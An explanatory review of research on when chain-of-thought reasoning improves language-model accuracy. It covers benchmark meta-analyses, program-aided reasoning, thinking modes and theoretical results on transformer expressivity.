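# Which tasks chain-of-thought helps, and how much of the gain running code captures

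## Three ways for a language model to reach an answer

Chain-of-thought (CoT) is text in which a language model works through a problem before it gives an answer. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network computes a probability for each possible next token from all the text so far. The software then picks one and appends it, and the network runs again on the longer text. Since 2022, researchers have found that chain-of-thought raises accuracy by tens of percentage points on some tasks and does not change it, or lowers it, on others. They also found that on many of the tasks where it helps, a model can do at least as well by writing a short program and having a computer run it.

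A language model runs through the same number of layers for each token, whether that token completes a nursery rhyme or the product of two ten-digit numbers. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) points out that a model that must answer at once therefore cannot use more computation on a harder problem. Written steps loosen this limit because each extra token means another run through the network. They also serve as memory. To add 29 and 57, the model in the paper's example writes that 9 and 7 give 6 with 1 to carry, and the carried 1 is then part of the input when the model adds 2 and 5. Nye and colleagues also expected written steps to limit errors, because a written digit has an exact value, while numbers inside the network can drift a little at every stage and the errors can build up. Theorists have since proved results about how much written steps add in principle.

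### One word problem, three routes

*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) uses this problem as its opening illustration. A bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and takes back 6 unsold loaves from a grocery store. How many loaves does it have left? The answer is 74.

In *direct answering*, the model gives its answer without writing any steps first. The whole response might be "74", and the model has to do any adding and subtracting within the few runs that produce those digits. Experimenters usually ask for a direct answer in the prompt and then have to check that they got one. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) recorded where the answer appeared in each output to make sure that it came early.

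*Chain-of-thought* means intermediate steps that the model writes before its answer, whether a prompt elicits them or training has made them habitual. In the chain that Gao and colleagues print for the bakery problem, the model starts with 200 loaves, adds 93 and 39 to get 132, and then computes 200 − 132 − 6 = 62. The arithmetic is correct, but the answer is wrong because the model subtracts the 6 returned loaves instead of adding them back.

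In *program-aided reasoning* the model writes a program and an external interpreter or solver runs it to produce the answer. For the bakery, a few lines of Python are enough:

```python
baked = 200
sold = 93 + 39
returned = 6
answer = baked - sold + returned
```

Python computes 74. The model has done no arithmetic at all; it has only chosen which quantities to add and which to subtract.

The example separates two jobs that a chain-of-thought does together. *Planning* turns the question into a formal specification, here an expression with the right signs. *Execution* carries out the specification. In the printed chain, the planning was wrong but the execution was correct. An interpreter doesn't fix that kind of error. If the model had written `- returned` in the last line, Python would have computed 62 just as reliably. Gao and colleagues built their method mainly for the opposite failure,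 where the decomposition is correct but the calculation is wrong.

### The benchmarks

A handful of public test sets supply most of the evidence.

| Benchmark | Content |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems like the bakery one, 1,319 of them in the test set |
| GSM-Hard | GSM8K questions in which a random integer of up to seven digits replaces one of the numbers |
| MATH | Problems from high-school mathematics competitions |
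| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from algebra to law |
| BIG-Bench Hard | A collection of difficult tasks, most of them algorithmic, arithmetic or logical |
| CommonsenseQA | Multiple-choice questions on everyday knowledge, such as where along a river an upright cup would fill on a sunny day |
| FOLIO | Short sets of English premises, each with a conclusion to judge true, false or unknown, and a translation into first-order logic |

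Gao and colleagues made GSM-Hard because about half the numbers in GSM8K are integers from 0 to 8, so a model may answer correctly even if it can't do arithmetic in general. MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard each mix very different kinds of questions, so an average over either can hide a large gain on one part and none on the rest.

Several of these tests are old for this field. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) already described GSM8K and MATH as no longer useful for telling the best models apart. In the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the largest Qwen3 model scored 94.4% on GSM8K before any training as an assistant, given four worked examples with steps. Such tests can still be informative here because the comparison is between two ways of using the same model. The *CoT gain* is a model's accuracy on a task with chain-of-thought minus its accuracy on the same task with direct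 answering, in percentage points.

### From scratchpads to programs

The early results come from models that newer ones have long surpassed, but the experiments' designs still shape how researchers measure the gain. Some of the unevenness in the gain was already visible in those results.

Nye and colleagues trained models to write intermediate steps in what they called a scratchpad. On sums of up to eight digits, models above a certain size learned to add with a scratchpad, while models without one failed even at the largest size tested, a billion parameters. In another test, a model of about 137 billion parameters predicted the output of small synthetic Python programs. After training, its accuracy was 20% when it predicted the output directly and 41.5% when it first wrote out each executed line and the resulting values of the variables. But on programs written by people, with only 374 tasks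 to train on, the scratchpad model did worse, getting 5% right compared with 10% for the direct model.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the training with a prompt containing eight worked examples, each with a question, a few sentences of reasoning and an answer. The model then answered new questions in the same format. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM improved from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a CoT gain of 39 points. Gains appeared only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more, and were tiny or negative on single-step problems.

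The same team tested what about the steps improved accuracy. In one control the model wrote only an equation before its answer, in another it wrote a row of dots as long as the equation instead, and in a third it wrote the reasoning after the answer. Accuracy with the dots or the late reasoning was about the same as with direct answering. The equation alone helped little on GSM8K but did help on problems of one or two steps. Wei and colleagues concluded that expressing the steps in natural language was itself useful. The result with dots is weaker evidence than it looks, because these models had not been taught to use dots for anything.

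They also read 50 wrong chains from a smaller model, LaMDA. Of these, 46% had only a minor fault, either a slip in calculation, a misplaced symbol, or one missing step. The other 54% had serious errors of understanding or coherence. An interpreter could have fixed only some of the minor faults.

Chain-of-thought prompting doesn't require worked examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the question, let the model write, then gave the model its own text back with a second prompt asking for the final answer. With an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K but fell from 68.8% to 64.6% on CommonsenseQA.

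The results also show how easily a bad baseline can make chain-ofthought appear to help. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several unstated steps, direct answering scored 12.7% with one wording of the answer prompt, and chain-of-thought scored 54.8%. With another wording, direct answering scored 54.3% and chain-of-thought scored 52.3%, 2 points lower. Guessing would score far above 12.7%, so the apparent 42-point gain under the first wording probably arose because direct answers were in the wrong format.

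In November 2022, Gao and colleagues introduced program-aided reasoning with PAL, and Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) did so in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. Chen, Ma and colleagues argued for running the calculation as code because a model's errors accumulate. If a model gets each addition right 90% of the time, it gets a chain of 50 additions right with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A Python loop avoids these errors, and a library can solve a cubic equation that the model cannot. With Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, they measured accuracy on GSM8K of 19.7% for direct answering, 63.1% for chain-of-thought and 71.6% for programs. Gao and colleagues also reported better accuracy with programs than with chain-of-thought on all 13 of their tasks.

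These programs also contained natural language. PAL prompts could include English comments beside the code, and both groups gave the variables meaningful names. When Chen and colleagues prompted without examples, models sometimes reasoned in the comments, so the team lowered the probability of the symbol that begins a Python comment. Comparisons between reasoning in words and reasoning in code therefore seldom separate the two completely.

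### Thinking mode

In all this work, the steps came from a prompt or from training on steps written by people or programs. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to write a long chain-of-thought before every answer. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one such procedure in detail. The model, R1-Zero, was given no reasoning to imitate. It produced 16 responses to each question, and a rule scored each response for a correct final answer and for following the required format. Training then made the responses that scored above their group's average more likely. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a demanding American school mathematics exam, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% as the responses grew longer. That rise measures the effect of training on the reasoning rather than the gain from CoT,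 because the model wrote its reasoning before its answer at both the start and the end of training.

*Thinking mode* is a setting in which a model trained in this way writes a long chain-of-thought before answering. Users can switch it off in many such models. Qwen3 has both modes in one network. To turn thinking off, software puts an empty thinking section at the start of the response, and the model goes straight to its answer. Users can also cap the length of the thinking. If the model reaches the cap, the software cuts the thinking short and inserts a sentence telling the model to answer from what it has.

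For the first stage of this model's reasoning training, the Qwen Team kept mathematics, code, logic and science problems whose answers they could verify, and removed those that an earlier model could already solve without chain-of-thought. The model therefore learned long reasoning on tasks where working in steps was already known to help, which matters for any claim about where thinking helps.

With thinking switched off, a model still writes more than a direct answer. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 averaged 153 tokens on GSM8K with thinking off and 744 with it on. A GSM8K answer is a number of a few digits, so most of those 153 tokens are presumably the step-by-step solution that modern assistants give unasked. If so, comparing thinking on with thinking off compares a long chain with a short one, and may understate how much the steps contribute.

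According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a prompt that asks Fable 5.2 to answer without deliberating does not stop it from thinking, except at the lowest effort setting. A researcher who relied on such a prompt would record an answer as direct even though the model had produced a hidden chain of thought first. Even with thinking turned on, Claude may skip the steps on a simple request, according to Anthropic's *Thinking* documentation.

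Outsiders can no longer test several leading models in the direct condition. Anthropic's interface rejects requests to turn thinking off for Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, though the smaller Haiku 5.5 accepts them at all but the two highest effort levels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists "low" as the least reasoning available, while OpenAI allows "none" for the lighter GPT-6.1 Terra. Google Cloud offers no way to turn thinking off for Gemini 3 Pro or 3.1 Pro. Anthropic also returns at most a summary of the thinking. Experiments that need both a direct baseline and the full chain of thought have to use open models, or older and smaller commercial ones.

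### Two questions

Early tests did not establish which tasks models answer more accurately when they write out steps. The tests found large gains in arithmetic and a loss on CommonsenseQA, but they covered few tasks and weak models. Results on StrategyQA also showed that a choice of wording could create or remove a gain.

It also leaves open why steps help when they do. In a chain like the bakery one, the model chooses the operations and carries them out in the same sentences, so a higher score doesn't show whether the benefit came from the words or from a computation that four lines of Python would have done as well.

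## The meta-analysis that located the gain in mathematics and logic

Sprague and colleagues studied which tasks benefit from chain-of-thought by collecting other researchers' published comparisons and running their own on 20 datasets with 14 models. They released the paper in September 2024 and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025. In both the published comparisons and their own, they found large gains in mathematics and symbol manipulation, smaller gains in logic, and very little gain elsewhere. Every model they ran dates from 2024 or earlier and none had a thinking mode, so the results concern reasoning steps that a prompt elicits.

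### The literature survey

The survey started with the 4,642 papers from the 2024 editions of ICLR and two language-processing conferences, EACL and NAACL. A text search found 516 that used "CoT" or "chain-of-thought" at least twice. The team checked these by hand and kept the ones that compared chain-of-thought with direct answering on the same model and dataset, scored from 0 to 100. That left 110 papers with 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets.

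The team left out models that take images, models fine-tuned to write chains, and systems with external tools. It also left out methods that run the model several times on each question, such as taking a vote over many sampled chains, because they use more computation than direct answering, which would make the comparison unclear. Chain-of-thought also uses more computation than direct answering, so the same objection applies to the comparisons the team kept.

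When a paper had tried several prompts, the team took the best score for each condition. This gives some protection against bad baselines like the one in Kojima and colleagues' StrategyQA tests, but only if the paper tried more than one wording. The highest of several noisy scores also tends to be too high, which gives a small unfair advantage to the condition with more prompts. In papers about chain-of-thought, that condition is probably chain-of-thought.

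The team then sorted the tasks into 14 categories by their descriptions, without looking at the scores. "Symbolic and algorithmic" covered tasks that a program can solve, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a graph. The average gain from chain-of-thought was 14.2 points in that category, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logical reasoning. Across all the other categories, which include commonsense, reading comprehension, text classification and translation, average accuracy was 56.1 with direct answering and 56.8 with chain-of-thought. Some of that 0.7-point gain may also come from mathematics, because one of these categories holds mixed collections such as MMLU, which include mathematics questions.

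Researchers tend to try chain-of-thought where they expect it to work, and they have more reason to report it when it does, so published comparisons are not a random sample. That bias should inflate the gains in every category, so it can't easily explain an average close to zero outside mathematics and logic. The opposite bias is also possible, because researchers proposing a replacement for chain-of-thought have a reason to show it doing badly, and the survey included comparisons whether or not they were central to the paper. The 1,218 comparisons also aren't fully independent, since each paper supplied 11 on average and one group's habits can count many times.

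### Twenty datasets under one protocol

The team avoided most of these problems by running the comparisons themselves. The 14 models ranged from the small Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the strongest available at the time. The team tested every model zero-shot, meaning without worked examples, using one prompt that asked only for the answer and another that asked for steps first. They also tested ten of the models few-shot, with worked examples in the prompt, on the datasets that had them.

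The team grouped the datasets into five types. One of these, "soft reasoning", covers tasks that need several inferences in ordinary language, such as questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT) or short murder mysteries. The table gives zero-shot averages over all 14 models, and its last column divides the gain by the error rate under direct answering.

| Type | Examples | Direct (%) | CoT (%) | Gain (points) | Errors removed |
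|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | GSM8K, MATH | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 | 36% |
| Symbolic | BIG-Bench Hard, FOLIO | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 | 20% |
| Knowledge | MMLU, school science exams | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 | 16% |
| Soft reasoning | LSAT, murder mysteries | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 | 5% |
| Commonsense | CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 | 4% |

The last column matters because a model that gets 75% right can gain at most 25 points, while one that gets 23% right can gain up to 77. Measured by errors removed, mathematics still comes first and commonsense last. Knowledge comes much closer to the symbolic tasks, though much of its gain comes from mathematical questions in MMLU and its harder version, MMLU Pro.

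The largest gains Sprague and colleagues highlight are 66.9 points on GSM8K, where Llama 3.1 8B went from 18.5% to 85.4%, and 41.6 points on MATH, where Llama 3.1 70B went from 22.8% to 64.4%. Their full results include slightly larger gains of 67.2 points for Qwen2 7B on GSM8K and 45.3 points for GPT-4o mini on MATH. The strongest models gained less on GSM8K because they were better at answering directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, got 62.2% right without written steps and 96.1% with them.

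On CommonsenseQA, chain-of-thought lowered accuracy for nine of the 14 models and never raised it by more than 1.6 points. On the reading comprehension part of the LSAT, it lowered accuracy for eight models and raised it for six, with an average loss of 0.4 points.

GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, lowers the average gain for mathematics. The team counted it as mathematical, and the models averaged about 24% on it both with and without chain-of-thought, while guessing among four options gives 25%. Even GPT-4o, which solved 95.8% of GSM8K with chain-of-thought, scored 23.7% on GPQA with it and 25.9% without. A test on which no model beats guessing can't show a gain, and such similar scores from models of very different strength suggest a fault in the prompts or the scoring. Without GPQA, the average gain in mathematics would be about 37 points.

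### How sound the comparison is

The team checked where each answer began and found that the models did answer directly when told to. With direct prompts, the answer usually began within the first 60 characters, while with chain-of-thought it began hundreds or thousands of characters in. This check matters more for newer models, because *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that several of them keep writing out inferences when thinking is off or at its minimum.

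Reading the answers caused more trouble. A program extracted each final answer, and for some models and datasets it failed on 10% to 15% of the outputs. The team's own figures show that these failures can create a gain, hide one, or produce a loss:

- On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, GPT-4o mini seemed to gain 10.7 points from chain-of-thought. The program could not read 10.0% of its direct answers, but it read all of its answers with steps.
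- On CommonsenseQA, Llama 3.1 8B seemed to lose 6.4 points. The program could not read 8.6% of its answers with steps, compared with 1.1% of its direct answers.
- On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 70B scored 85.6% zero-shot with steps, with 10.5% of the answers unreadable. With worked examples to show the format, it scored 96.1% and almost every answer was readable.

Errors of this size are too small to explain a 60-point gain on GSM8K, but they could explain a gain or loss of a few points for one model on one dataset. Most of the results outside mathematics are that small, so any one of them deserves little trust.

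The wording of the chain-of-thought prompt mattered less. The team tried four common wordings on seven datasets with Llama 3.1 8B, and none was consistently best. When worked examples were added, mostly the same datasets benefited, but the size of the gain could change a lot. On the easier deductive problems in ContextHub, a dataset of logic problems framed as everyday situations, Gemini 1.5 Flash gained 8.8 points zero-shot and 39.5 points few-shot. One exception was a dataset about assigning people to jobs, where a gain appeared only with examples. The team thinks this is because the last step of the method is hard to describe in a prompt and much clearer in an example. So a zero-shot prompt can also fail to produce a gain because it doesn't make clear which steps to take.

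The model also does more computation with chain-of-thought, which alone might account for a gain. On GSM8K, GPT-4o wrote an average of 1,035 characters before its answer with chain-of-thought and 28 without. On CommonsenseQA, it wrote 1,086 with chain-of-thought and 10 without, yet its accuracy fell from 87.3% to 86.5%. The extra computation was about the same on both datasets, so it can't explain why only GSM8K showed a gain. The team did not test whether, in mathematics, the model could have used the same amount of computation just as effectively in some other way, for instance by sampling many direct answers and taking the most common.

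The datasets also differ in format. In GSM8K, GSM-Hard and MATH, the model has to produce an answer, while 11 of the 13 commonsense, knowledge and soft-reasoning datasets use multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. Options help a model that answers directly, because it can guess or recognise an answer it couldn't have worked out. The gain from chain-of-thought on the mathematics datasets may therefore come from their open questions rather than from the mathematics.

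The two remaining datasets offer a partial check. MuSiQue's questions require linking several facts, and the model answers in a few words. Chain-of-thought changed accuracy there by an average of −1.2 points, with results between −12.7 and +4.0. BiGGen Bench uses free responses, and the team dropped categories whose tasks call for written reasoning. The average change there was +0.8 points, but individual models ranged from −23.7 to +12.1. The results vary too much for that average to rule out a real gain of several points.

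Better evidence comes from multiple-choice mathematical questions. MMLU is entirely multiple choice, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 46.8% to 88.4% on its elementary mathematics questions. BIG-Bench Hard was also multiple choice in these tests, and GPT-4o mini gained 28 points on it. Answer options therefore don't prevent a large gain when the question calls for calculation or symbol manipulation. It is harder to tell from two datasets whether some open-ended tasks outside mathematics would show a large gain. The team also tested very little long-horizon planning, such as arranging a trip under many constraints.

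### Testing the small gains for significance

Sprague and colleagues used a paired bootstrap to test which gains on the 13 datasets outside mathematics and symbolic reasoning were larger than chance would produce. This method resamples the questions many times and recomputes the difference between the results with and without chain-of-thought each time. Testing 14 models on 13 datasets makes 182 comparisons, and about nine of those would look significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 even if chain-of-thought did nothing. They therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, and accepted a gain only if its p-value was below 0.00027.

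Of the 182 comparisons, 59 (32%) passed. MMLU and MMLU Pro account for 26 of these, out of a possible 28. StrategyQA passed for ten models, and MuSR, a collection of story-based puzzles that includes the murder mysteries, passed for six. Both were designed to need several steps. The other 17 are spread over the remaining datasets and models.

The team asked whether these gains are significant and answered "mostly no". That is fair as a count, but a threshold this strict misses many real effects. Suppose a dataset has 300 questions, and the two conditions lead to different results on 60 of them. The standard error of the gain is then √60 / 300, or about 2.6 points, and a gain must reach about 3.6 standard errors, or 9 points, to pass. A true gain of 5 points would usually fail. The test therefore supports the claim that gains outside mathematics are seldom large, but it can't show that they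 are zero. A significant gain also doesn't prove that the steps improved the reasoning, because unreadable direct answers can produce one too.

### The equals sign

Chain-of-thought improved almost every model's score on MMLU and MMLU Pro, which cover subjects from law to medicine. This was an obvious problem for the claim that it helps mainly with mathematics. Results for individual subjects gave a first hint that mathematics still accounted for much of the gain. For Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, the team listed the three subjects in each collection where chain-of-thought removed the largest share of errors. Half of those 12 entries had "math" or "mathematics" in their names. Business was also on the list, and its questions often involved calculations about money. Medical genetics was listed too, but its score rose only from 93% to 97%, a difference of four questions out of 100.

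Grouping questions by subject was too coarse, so the team looked for a rule to pick out the individual questions that a model answers correctly with chain-of-thought and wrongly without it. It first trained a simple statistical classifier on the words and symbols in the questions and in the models' chains. The most predictive feature was the equals sign, and a rule that used only that sign did as well as the full classifier.

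The team put a question in one group if an "=" appeared in its text or in the chain the model wrote for it, and in the other group if not. They then computed how much each group contributed to the model's total gain. GPT-4o, for example, gained 4.2 points on MMLU. Questions with an equals sign contributed 2.4 of those points (58% of the gain), though they made up only 10.3% of the questions. The gain was therefore about 23 points within that group and about 2 points among the other questions.

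| Model | MMLU gain | Share from questions with "=" | MMLU Pro gain | Share from questions with "=" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.0 | 10% | 1.6 | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.9 | 94% | 11.4 | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 58% | 17.7 | 97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2 | 72% | 16.2 | 92% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.9 | 52% | 10.0 | 86% |

The paper's best-known figure is that up to 95% of the gain on MMLU comes from questions with an equals sign. That is close to the top of the range across the 14 models, which runs from 10% to 100% with a median of about 62%. For most models, then, a sizeable part of the MMLU gain comes from questions without an equals sign. This fits the team's statement that the two conditions are almost equally accurate on those questions, because they make up nine-tenths of the test and a gain of one or two points on them adds up. The evidence from MMLU Pro is stronger. The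 gains are larger, which makes the shares more stable, and the median share is about 89%.

The main weakness of the test is that the equals sign may appear only in the chain. Whether a question counts as mathematical then depends partly on the same text that might have helped the model answer it. A model will probably write an equation if it can work out how to calculate the answer, but may write a vague paragraph if it can't, and that question would then be left out of the group with the sign even if it calls for arithmetic. This would make the gain in that group look larger than the gain on mathematical questions in general. Errors in the other direction are also possible, since a model can work out in words that half of twelve is six, and a programming question can contain an equals sign without any mathematics.

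The share of questions with a sign varies by model, from 8.3% to 10.9% on MMLU and from 35.2% to 44.1% on MMLU Pro. It would be the same for every model if only the questions decided the sorting. So how each model writes its answer affects the sorting, but most of it seems to come from the questions. The breakdown by subject doesn't depend on the models' output, and it leads to a similar conclusion. Sorting by signs in the question alone would have been cleaner still, and more useful in practice, because the current rule requires the model to write the chain before anyone can tell whether it was worth writing.

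### Memorised answers and a rival leaderboard

A reader on the Hugging Face page for the paper by Sprague and colleagues suggested two reasons why MMLU might gain so little from chain-of-thought. One was that MMLU consists mainly of knowledge questions, which fits the equals-sign test. The other was contamination, the presence of the questions and their answers in the models' training data. A model that has memorised an answer can give it directly, so the steps appear to add nothing.

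The team had considered this and gave four reasons to trust its general conclusions. Some of the models were small and had less capacity to memorise. Direct answering did badly on GSM-Hard, so models are unlikely to have memorised much of it. MuSR and BiGGen Bench were recent, and the literature survey included older models.

These replies are more convincing for mathematics than for other tasks. Contamination would make the mathematical gains look too small, so it doesn't undermine the claim that they are large. It is a greater concern for datasets like MMLU and CommonsenseQA, where direct scores are high and gains are small. For those, the team can point only to the small models, the older models and the two recent datasets. Six models did gain significantly on MuSR, as one would expect if memorised answers were hiding gains on older tests, but MuSR's multi-step design explains the result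 equally well, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The same reader also objected that chain-of-thought does help strongly with reasoning outside mathematics, and pointed to a public leaderboard. Hugging Face's *Introducing the Open Chain of Thought Leaderboard* explains that it ranks models by their CoT gain on the LSAT and on LogiQA, another logical reasoning test. Each model writes its chains in six ways, using two prompts and three methods of choosing tokens, and the leaderboard shows the best of the six gains for each task. Taking the best of six exaggerates the benefit. If chain-of-thought had no effect and the six measurements were independent, each with a standard error of 3 points, the best would still average almost 4 points above zero. They are not fully independent, so the real bias is probably smaller. The leaderboard does avoid inflating the gain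 through unreadable direct answers, because it scores direct answering by the probability the model gives each option. Hugging Face also found that chain-of-thought sometimes lowered accuracy, and that no single way of writing the chains was best for every model and task.

Sprague and colleagues also tested the 14 models on the LSAT, with one zero-shot chain per question. On average, chain-of-thought changed accuracy by −0.4 points on reading comprehension, −0.7 on logical reasoning and +2.1 on analytical reasoning, the part with puzzles about schedules and seating. These averages give little support to the reader's objection, but the models differed widely. GPT-4o gained 6.7, 3.4 and 7.8 points on the three parts, while Gemini 1.5 Pro lost between 1 and 4 points on each. Across all soft reasoning, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each gained 8.1 points, four times the average. They also had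 the two highest soft-reasoning scores, so the small average gain may not show how much chain-of-thought helps stronger models.

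## What makes a task symbolic, and whether that predicts the gain

The claim that chain-of-thought helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning depends on which tasks count as symbolic. Sprague and colleagues call a question q symbolic if some map f turns it into an expression S = f(q) in a "natural", "well agreed-upon" formal system, and a solver can derive the answer from S. Finding S is the planning step, and solving it is the execution step. For "12 × 4", the system is arithmetic and f barely changes the question. First-order logic and the formal languages for describing planning problems also qualify as systems.

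The words "natural" and "agreed" are essential to this definition. Without them every question would be symbolic, because f could compute the answer itself and output it as S. The team's example of a non-symbolic question is the CommonsenseQA question about where on a river an upright cup would catch water on a sunny day. The team concedes that someone could build a physical simulation of the river, but there is no standard way to do it.

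Between these ends the team places MuSR, whose murder mysteries rest on a simple rule:

motive(X) ∧ means(X) ∧ opportunity(X) ⟹ murderer(X)

Applying the rule is trivial once the three facts are known for each suspect. The hard part is deciding, for example, whether a paragraph about an unpaid debt gives someone a motive. The map f has to supply facts that the story never states, which takes a language model or a person. The less symbolic a task is, the more work shifts from the solver to f.

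The definition doesn't cover how much work the solver has to do. "12 × 4" is fully symbolic, but most models can recall the answer, and Wei and colleagues found tiny or negative gains on single-step problems. When Sprague and colleagues explain their results, they add that chain-of-thought beats direct answering only where the steps need a lot of tracing and computation.

### The borderline datasets

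In the literature survey, the team looked at the ten largest gains outside the mathematics, symbolic and logic categories, and found a symbolic component in several of the tasks. BIG-Bench Navigate, where the model decides whether a list of moves leads back to the start, is a spatial task that depends on counting steps. A BIG-Bench task about when an event could have happened requires deduction. Each question in MMLU's Moral Scenarios asks for two independent judgements, and the answer options combine them. The team said only that a task on legal arguments in civil procedure requires substantial reasoning, which doesn't necessarily make it symbolic. It had no clear explanation for the gains on a few others, including a test of how well models state their own confidence.

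The table gives average zero-shot gains across the 14 models in the team's own experiments (13 for the murder mysteries), calculated from each model's scores.

| Dataset | Place on the spectrum | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Symbolic | +52.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Mostly symbolic | +15.3 |
| MuSR murder mysteries | In between | +10.4 |
| FOLIO | Symbolic | +6.5 |
| StrategyQA | Mostly non-symbolic | +4.3 |
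| LSAT analytical reasoning | Symbolic puzzles, though the team counted them as soft reasoning | +2.1 |
| MuSiQue | In between | −1.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | Non-symbolic | −1.3 |

The definition correctly predicts the gains at the two ends of the range, but not in the middle. Chain-of-thought helped more on the murder mysteries than on FOLIO, although every FOLIO problem comes with a translation into first-order logic. The LSAT puzzles about schedules and seating translate readily into formal constraints, but they gained very little. Even with chain-of-thought, the models averaged only 28% on those puzzles, while guessing among five options gives 20%. Being symbolic is not enough, because chain-of-thought can only help on a task that the model can carry out in writing.

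MuSiQue's result is harder to explain away, because the models answered most of its questions correctly. The team calls it semi-symbolic because its questions have an explicit multi-step structure, like that of "What is the capital of the country whose scientist discovered penicillin?" A database could evaluate this question if it were written as capital(country(discoverer(penicillin))). StrategyQA, which the team classed as commonsense, gained more than MuSiQue. The team attributes StrategyQA's small gain to its steps being simple to execute, and that probably applies to MuSiQue too.

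The definition predicts the contrast between mathematics and commonsense, since the team sorted the surveyed tasks by their descriptions and not by their scores. The explanations of the outliers are weaker evidence, because the team looked for symbolic ingredients in datasets with large gains, and the same search would probably find some in datasets without large gains. If joining two moral judgements counts as symbolic, then so does asking whether Aristotle used a laptop, which requires comparing two dates. A fairer test would have people rate the questions for symbolic content before anyone ran a model on them.

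### Steps that must happen in order

The number of steps a task requires in sequence may also predict the gain. Most current language models are transformers, which process all the tokens of a text in parallel within each layer and pass the results to the next. The number of layers therefore limits how many operations can build on one another before the model produces a token, however long the question is.

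This limit matters only for some problems. A thousand people could count the vowels in a book by taking a page each and adding up their totals. But suppose a ball is under one of five cups and someone swaps the cups many times. The obvious way to find the ball is to follow the swaps in order, and nobody knows a method that takes a fixed number of parallel rounds no matter how many swaps there are.

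Complexity theorists study this difference with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, which lets a circuit count. Adding long lists of numbers, multiplying and sorting are all in TC⁰. The class NC¹ includes all of TC⁰ and lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input's length. The cup problem is among the hardest in NC¹. Theorists widely believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, but nobody had proved this as of September 2026.

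*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that essentially all known results place transformers without chain-of-thought inside TC⁰. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how this limit changes with the number of steps the transformer writes.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
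| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems that need memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Every task of tracking a fixed set of states, including the cup problem, and some others |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time (the class P) |

A few steps therefore add little in theory, and Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete reasoning problem where a logarithmic number of steps would help. Their proof that about n steps add real power assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Their positive results also assume small changes to the standard transformer design and an idealised form of attention, the mechanism that combines information from different tokens.

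Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved similar results for two kinds of school mathematics, arithmetic expressions with brackets and systems of linear equations. They used a finite set of numbers so that each number was one token. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a transformer of any fixed depth and reasonable width fails to answer such problems directly once they are long enough. If it writes out the working in ordinary mathematical notation, a transformer of constant size can solve them at any length, with five layers for the arithmetic and four for the equations. Direct answering fails because too little of the work can happen in parallel, not because there is too much work. Writing out the steps makes the effective depth grow with the length of the chain.

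Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, assumed that the network stores each number with a fixed number of bits. Direct answering is then limited to AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the majority gates. This limit doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture, because circuits in AC⁰ provably can't tell whether a long string of bits has an odd number of ones. With T written steps, a transformer can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. The team also trained transformers on four tasks. Modular addition (adding numbers and keeping the remainder) is easy to do in parallel, but composing permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating circuits seem to need steps in order. On those three tasks, models without written steps needed many layers or failed, while models with written steps succeeded with only a few layers.

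### Why the limit does not set the score

These theorems describe what happens as questions get longer and longer, but benchmark questions are short. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how far small transformers could get without written steps. The models had to combine a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, drawn from a set of 60 called A₅, which is a harder relative of the cup problem. They were trained with the correct running result at every position. Models with two layers could follow about 8 rearrangements, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight about 110.

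The bakery problem takes only three operations, so depth alone can't explain a gain of 52 points on GSM8K. Long additions and multiplications don't strictly need sequential steps either, since both are in TC⁰. Neither does Navigate, since a fixed-depth circuit can add up the turns and then the distances. If the gain depended only on steps that must happen in order, none of these tasks would need chain-of-thought.

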